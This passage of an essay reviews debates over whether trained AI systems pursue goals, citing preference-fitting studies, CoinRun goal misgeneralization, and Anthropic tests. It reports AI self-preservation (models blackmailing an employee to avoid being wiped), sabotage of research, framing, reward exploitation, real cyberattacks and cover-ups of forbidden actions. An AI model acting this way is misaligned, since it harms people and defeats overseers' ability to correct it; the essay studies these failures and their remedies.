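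Belrose and Pope also argue against *goal realism*, the view that an AI has a real inner goal that explains its behavior. They prefer to say that an AI learns many context-dependent habits, and that people describe some patterns in them as goals. This challenges the idea that an AI maximizes an explicit utility function at run time. They give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for *N* surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the lowest. They don't expect this system to blackmail anyone, even though it has an explicit objective and compares its options.

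If the language model proposes blackmail once in a billion plans, a batch of *N* = 1,000 has about a one in a million chance of including it. With ten billion plans, about ten would include blackmail, but Belrose and Pope expect something odder to score higher, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. Yudkowsky could fairly compare this to his smiley-face example, since it is a top-scoring result that nobody wanted. Still, the blackmail example shows that comparing expected utilities is not enough to reach Omohundro's conclusions. The machine must also generate the dangerous options, and its scoring must give them credit for their long-term effects.

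Belrose and Pope think that goal realism makes natural selection look impossible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Yudkowsky's 2001 example of an adding machine, which has reflexes but no goal, is similar to the frog. He and his critics agree about how frogs work, but disagree about whether a very capable AI will work the same way.

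### Machines that pursue goals without maximizing

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks what kind of goal-directedness that case needs. She based her outline of the case on many conversations and some reading, so her essay is better evidence of how people understood the argument than of what any one text says. An agent that always maximizes a utility function has reason to control anything that affects its goal. But exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real agent is at best what she calls a *pseudo-agent*. A "weak" pseudo-agent might keep a house tidy through a huge collection of if-then reflexes, without looking for new ways to tidy or trying to become more consistent.

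Grace doubts that buyers will want the most goal-directed systems. If maximizers are as dangerous as the argument claims, milder versions of the same problem should make them unpleasant to use, and companies may prefer something less goal-directed. This criticism is about run-time maximization and would apply even if training were perfect. It bears directly on Omohundro's claims about "almost any AI" in his talks.

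She also doubts that self-repair always leads toward a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it sets the two equal. This is a sensible local correction, but the agent still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a loop and are as inconsistent as before. Omohundro can reply that a more capable agent would look at the whole loop, but then his conclusion depends on how well the agent diagnoses itself.

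Grace discusses a 2009 post in which Yudkowsky warns that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of an AI's values could ruin the future. She compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Trained image generators almost never leave out the nose, and she suspects that the warning reflects an old plan to write human values down. That is doubtful, because Yudkowsky wanted an AI to learn Friendliness in 2001, and he and colleagues suggested in 2010 that it might learn values by watching people, questioning them and scanning their brains. Her comparison still has some force as a challenge to how badly he expected learning to go. But his argument is about whatever gets the highest score, which can look very different from the typical generated faces in her comparison.

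*Two Tales of AI Takeover* separates two assumptions that discussions of trained AI often merge: that training gives a system lasting preferences about outcomes, and that the system plans its actions to satisfy them. The essay targets Hubinger's account of AIs that fake good behavior and a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about an AI called Alex, which learns to value reward because its trainers reinforce whatever earns it. Cotra's story does contain a goal-transfer claim, but she wrote it long after 2008.

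In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) name Omohundro and Yudkowsky among the sources of the classic case for AI risk, which they say treats an AI's ultimate goal as a random draw from all possible goals. They argue that language models learned human-like goals by imitating people and don't appear to be maximizers of any kind. They add that newer reasoning models, which also train on problems with checkable answers, might fit the classic case better.

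Omohundro does not appear to assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random. His claim that most utility functions favor self-protection is about how many possible goals have that property, and he expected a system's actual preferences to depend on its origins. Assuming a random draw would be one way to get from his claim to a prediction about real machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review that cites Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's 2008 papers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that a tendency shared by most possible goals may not matter if future AIs have unusual goals, and that anyone who expects those goals to be arbitrary should explain why.

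### How well the charge fits the early texts

The critics aim at a wide range of texts, most of them later than 2008:

| Critic | Main target | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | *Superintelligence*; Yudkowsky's and MIRI's essays | that abilities and goals develop separately |
| Turner | reinforcement learning textbooks; *Superintelligence*; *AGI Ruin* | goal transfer and, in 2022, the optimum claim |
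| Belrose and Pope | Carlsmith's report on scheming | counting goals; run-time maximization of an inner goal |
| Grace | the case as people commonly present it; a 2009 post | run-time maximization; how closely learned values match |
| *Two Tales of AI Takeover* | Hubinger and Cotra | planning toward lasting preferences |
| Salib and Goldstein | *Superintelligence* and the work behind it | run-time maximization; randomly drawn goals |
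| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | the 2025 book | that goal transfer will fail |

Some passages in the early texts could support extending Turner's charge to them. Yudkowsky wrote that blind selection on chess would collapse an AI's supergoals into the simplest and most efficient one. Omohundro told his audience that people could build these systems with whatever preferences they liked. The smiley-face argument moves from what a recognizer accepts to what a superintelligence wants, and the only step in between is that engineers install the recognizer. A reader familiar with reinforcement learning, where textbooks describe agents as maximizing reward, could easily conclude from these passages that the machine wants whatever its makers score.

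The reply is that the derivations don't use these passages. Omohundro's self-protection argument holds even for a chess robot that has the wrong goal or plays badly. Yudkowsky's examples of evolved desires, tanks and smiles depend on the machine getting a goal its makers didn't intend, so they would no longer work if a reader added the optimum claim and goal transfer to them.

But this defense raises a problem, because if training doesn't reliably pass on its objective, it may not reliably produce a planner either. A defender who uses Robot B to explain why goals go wrong also has to accept that Robot B has no goals. The early authors answered that people would build planners on purpose because planners are useful, and that any system already pursuing a goal would make itself a better planner. Some present-day defenders add that the arguments are about the machines AI companies are trying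 to build, so the behavior of current models can't refute them. That is consistent with what Omohundro told his Memphis audience about systems becoming more rational as they grew more powerful. It also means that no one can use the old derivations to tell when a trained system has become the kind of machine they describe.

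## What experiments on trained models show about the premise

Experiments can test whether today's trained models rank outcomes consistently, choose actions for their predicted results, and pursue what their makers rewarded. They can't settle what the early texts meant.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

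They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model's answers can vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. The better the fitted curves predict answers the researchers held back, the more consistent the preferences are.

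The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference loop like that of Omohundro's driver in California. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a loop in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are loops. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

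Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Two of the results bear on particular drives. When the researchers added outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later reverse, larger models tended to rate the more severe reversals lower. This resembles the refusal of Omohundro's chess robot to take up checkers, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models also gave lower ratings to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. The chess robot would not rate an outcome lower for involving coercion, because its utility function counts only games.

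### What a good fit leaves open

A program could count how often each of the 500 outcomes appears near approving words in a large library and, given any two outcomes, always pick the one with the higher count. Its choices across all 124,750 possible pairs would fit a utility function perfectly. But the program wouldn't be maximizing anything in the world, because it doesn't predict what its answers will lead to and would give the same answers if nobody ever acted on them.

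Language models learn from text in which people constantly express preferences, so they could acquire a consistent ranking from that text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities of larger models grow more alike because their training data overlaps.

The researchers also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity, to predict each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as the direct fit. Information about the ranking is therefore present inside these networks, unlike in the tic-tac-toe program that looks up its replies in a table. However, a probe can detect information that a network doesn't use. Showing that a model uses this information would require altering the activity and checking that the model's choices change as predicted. Even then, the model might use it only to answer questions about preferences.

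The same network can also produce very different rankings. The researchers told a model that it was a particular politician and repeated the questions. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One sentence in the prompt changed the utility function that fitted the answers, so the function describes the character the model is playing and may not describe a lasting goal of the whole system.

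Forced choices also may not distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. When a model picked "A" regardless of the order of the options, the researchers counted it as indifferent, which was reasonable because it improved the fit. But an agent that can't compare dogs with diamonds might answer the same way, and no single utility function describes that agent. One could tell the two apart by making one option slightly better. An indifferent agent should then choose the improved option, whereas an agent that can't compare them may still have no preference.

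Such surveys are often criticized for recording what people say they would choose, which may differ from what they do. Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this criticism for two versions of GPT-4o by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors and placing the questions inside long software logs. The rankings stayed much the same, so the results probably do not depend on a particular wording, but the models were still only answering questions. A more informative experiment would tell a model that it can bring about an outcome by doing well on a task, and measure whether it tries harder for the outcomes it ranks higher.

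One of their own findings fits poorly with Omohundro's expectation that more capable systems will become more rational. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, on which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and more capable models generally fitted this kind of curve better. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.25 × the number of months it must wait:

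| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 six months later |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now | 1,000 | 600 |
| $1,000 in 24 months | 143 | 176 |

Today the agent would pay a small fee to exchange $1,000 in 24 months for $1,500 in 30 months. If it still used the same rule two years later, it would pay another fee to change back, and would end up with $1,000 minus both fees. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove this kind of vulnerability. The experiment didn't follow any model over time, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o would make both exchanges.

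### Wrong goals and erratic errors

A trained system that pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. A robot that always stops two meters to the right of its charger has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A second robot that is equally likely to stop two meters to the right or left has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

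Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though success rates were similar.

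Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors weren't always more coherent. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues tried to teach small networks to act as optimizers by training them to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same held for general AI systems, the early texts would be wrong about which is harder, since Yudkowsky expected ability to come more easily than the right goal.

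However, a system's results can vary while its goal stays the same. Robot A, for example, might try a different corridor on each trip because it has no information about which one is open. Behavior can also be consistent without any goal, as when Robot B reliably follows lamps. Error-incoherence is therefore a good measure of how predictable failures are, but only indirect evidence about whether a system maximizes something.

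The tasks also gave the models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. Most tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives suited them well. They further divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They worry that if the objective were badly chosen, the second gap would make up most of the bias as models improved. A more capable system would then fail more consistently, because it would be better at pursuing the wrong objective.

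This study and *Utility Engineering* measured different things, which is why they appear to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many one-letter answers before fitting utilities, and averaging reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging *E* answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size. A model can therefore have a stable average ranking of outcomes and still behave erratically during a single long task. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

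### A model that reasons like the chess robot

In some tests, models have produced Omohundro's self-protection argument almost step for step. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one fictional scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee is about to wipe it, and also finds emails that reveal the employee's affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being wiped would stop them from serving the goal, so they had to prevent it.

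This is an instrumental reason for self-protection, and nobody had told the model to protect itself. But its behavior also depended on details that shouldn't matter to a maximizer. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name doesn't change how useful sabotage is for the goal. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in science fiction would. If so, a model can reproduce the reasoning of Omohundro's machine because it has learned from stories about such machines.

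After further training, a model in the same scenario listed five options and considered what each would involve. It decided to accept the wipe, reasoning that blackmail would be wrong even if it served the goal. Its written reasoning still compared the options, but didn't calculate how well each would serve the goal. It looks more like following Yudkowsky's injunction against harming people, or like a person refusing to rob a bank.

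A model's written explanation may also be a poor guide to how it chose. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, their written explanations may therefore become weaker evidence about whether they maximize utility at run time.

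The cause of the blackmail bears on whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to protect themselves. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards in Claude's training had encouraged it, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from text. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reduced such behavior. But they used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so the results don't show what happens when developers reward a model just for completing difficult tasks. They say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in training that encouraged this.

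### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration that goal transfer can fail uses the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by rewarding it only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The agent became very good at reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran to the end.

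Because of the coin's position during training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so a better score could not have distinguished the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that practiced on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and had the same problem. The optimum claim could be true of such an agent even if the goal-transfer claim is false, as with the robot whose test lamps all hung over chargers.

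More varied levels largely fixed the problem. Di Langosco and colleagues found that agents went wrong less often as more of their training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly across the rightmost 20% of each level. Its agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level, including parts where it had never seen one. Yudkowsky's trainable differences would predict this, since the varied levels separated the coin from the end of the level, where it had always been before. The result also supports Hibbard's view that a good learner can extend a concept correctly beyond its examples.

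*CoinRun* reports a different remedy. Its agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there, and it came to pursue the coin correctly.

The results don't require the original agent to have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, though researchers often say it did. An agent with a large set of habits, such as running right and jumping over obstacles, would behave the same way. The experiment is good evidence against assuming goal transfer, but it doesn't show that training produced a planner with a different goal.

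Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they added a stage between a model's initial training on text and its training in good behavior. In this stage, the model read artificial documents about a specification of how it should behave. Two models that had read about different specifications could then go through identical training in good behavior and come out with different values, because what they had read affected how they generalized from the training examples. Those examples fitted both sets of values, just as the ten labeled images described earlier fitted 64 ways of sorting smiles.

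This result makes the goal-transfer claim harder to state for language models. Both models had the same training on the same examples, so their different values can't both be "what the training scored". Predicting a model's goals requires considering its whole history.

### Which lessons carry over

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would change Claude's behavior beyond the situations it had practiced. They measured misbehavior in scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to achieve its goal, involving blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in 22% of these tests. They then trained copies of it on different examples, whose length the table gives in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads:

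| Further training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples, which all show an AI refusing to misbehave, is the closest to what the tests measure, but it had the smallest effect. Adding reasons worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though they show a person facing the dilemma and the AI only advising.

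The model that had learned from the advice also misbehaved least overall in a separate automated audit. Training on temptations like those in the tests improved test scores but did not improve audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of that training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

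Neither outcome is simple goal transfer. The models that practiced refusing temptations learned something narrower than the good behavior their trainers wanted. Practice at giving advice also changed what the other model did when it faced a dilemma itself, which its training had not shown.

The rate of blackmail also fell, from 65% to 19%, when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging for Yudkowsky's old hope that an AI could learn reasons as well as answers, though the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work.

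Training can also pass on behavior that nobody chose. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained to imitate a teacher model's answers. It had picked up some unwanted habits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in Anthropic's fictional scenario. Removing certain small sets of prompts from the training data didn't get rid of these habits, but keeping those prompts and replacing the teacher's answers with another model's did. Selecting only examples that look good therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns only good behavior.

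Researchers disagree about how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents devised training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

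Both findings can be right. Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers could already measure, so the agents could try one method after another and keep what worked. It is harder to measure whether a change to a model's whole character has worked. The failures that most worried Yudkowsky are even harder to measure, because they would first appear when an AI gained an ability it never had during its tests.

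Researchers are also starting to measure what causes a model's traits to change during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical method for separating the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could eventually use it to replace some arguments based on evolution or on counting possible goals with measurements of real training runs.

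### More capable agents

None of these experiments tests Omohundro's claim that a system will make itself more rational. A test would require giving a model the means to examine and rewrite itself, then checking whether it removed its inconsistencies. For example, researchers could test whether a model that discounts money hyperbolically would choose to correct this in its successor, and whether it would write down its values first. The model would also need enough skill to make the change, since failure might show only that the task was too hard.

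Much of the evidence also comes from models that are now old. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when they applied their methods to later models, but they have no systematic evidence of how the effects change with scale. They also can't rule out that Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on their tests of misbehavior, would take catastrophic action in some situations.

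People at the leading companies share this concern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. Pachocki expects smarter machines to work in settings increasingly unlike their training, where they may not apply the values they learned. His concern resembles Yudkowsky's warning that a superintelligence's later actions are not drawn from the same distribution as its earlier ones.

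Lindsey reports that, outside planned experiments, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such an incident could come from a lasting goal, a bad habit or a misunderstanding of the situation, and the behavior alone may not show which. Lindsey's team therefore examines a model's internal activity to find out what led to it. If such methods become reliable, researchers could use them to tell whether a model acted because it predicted that the action would serve a goal.
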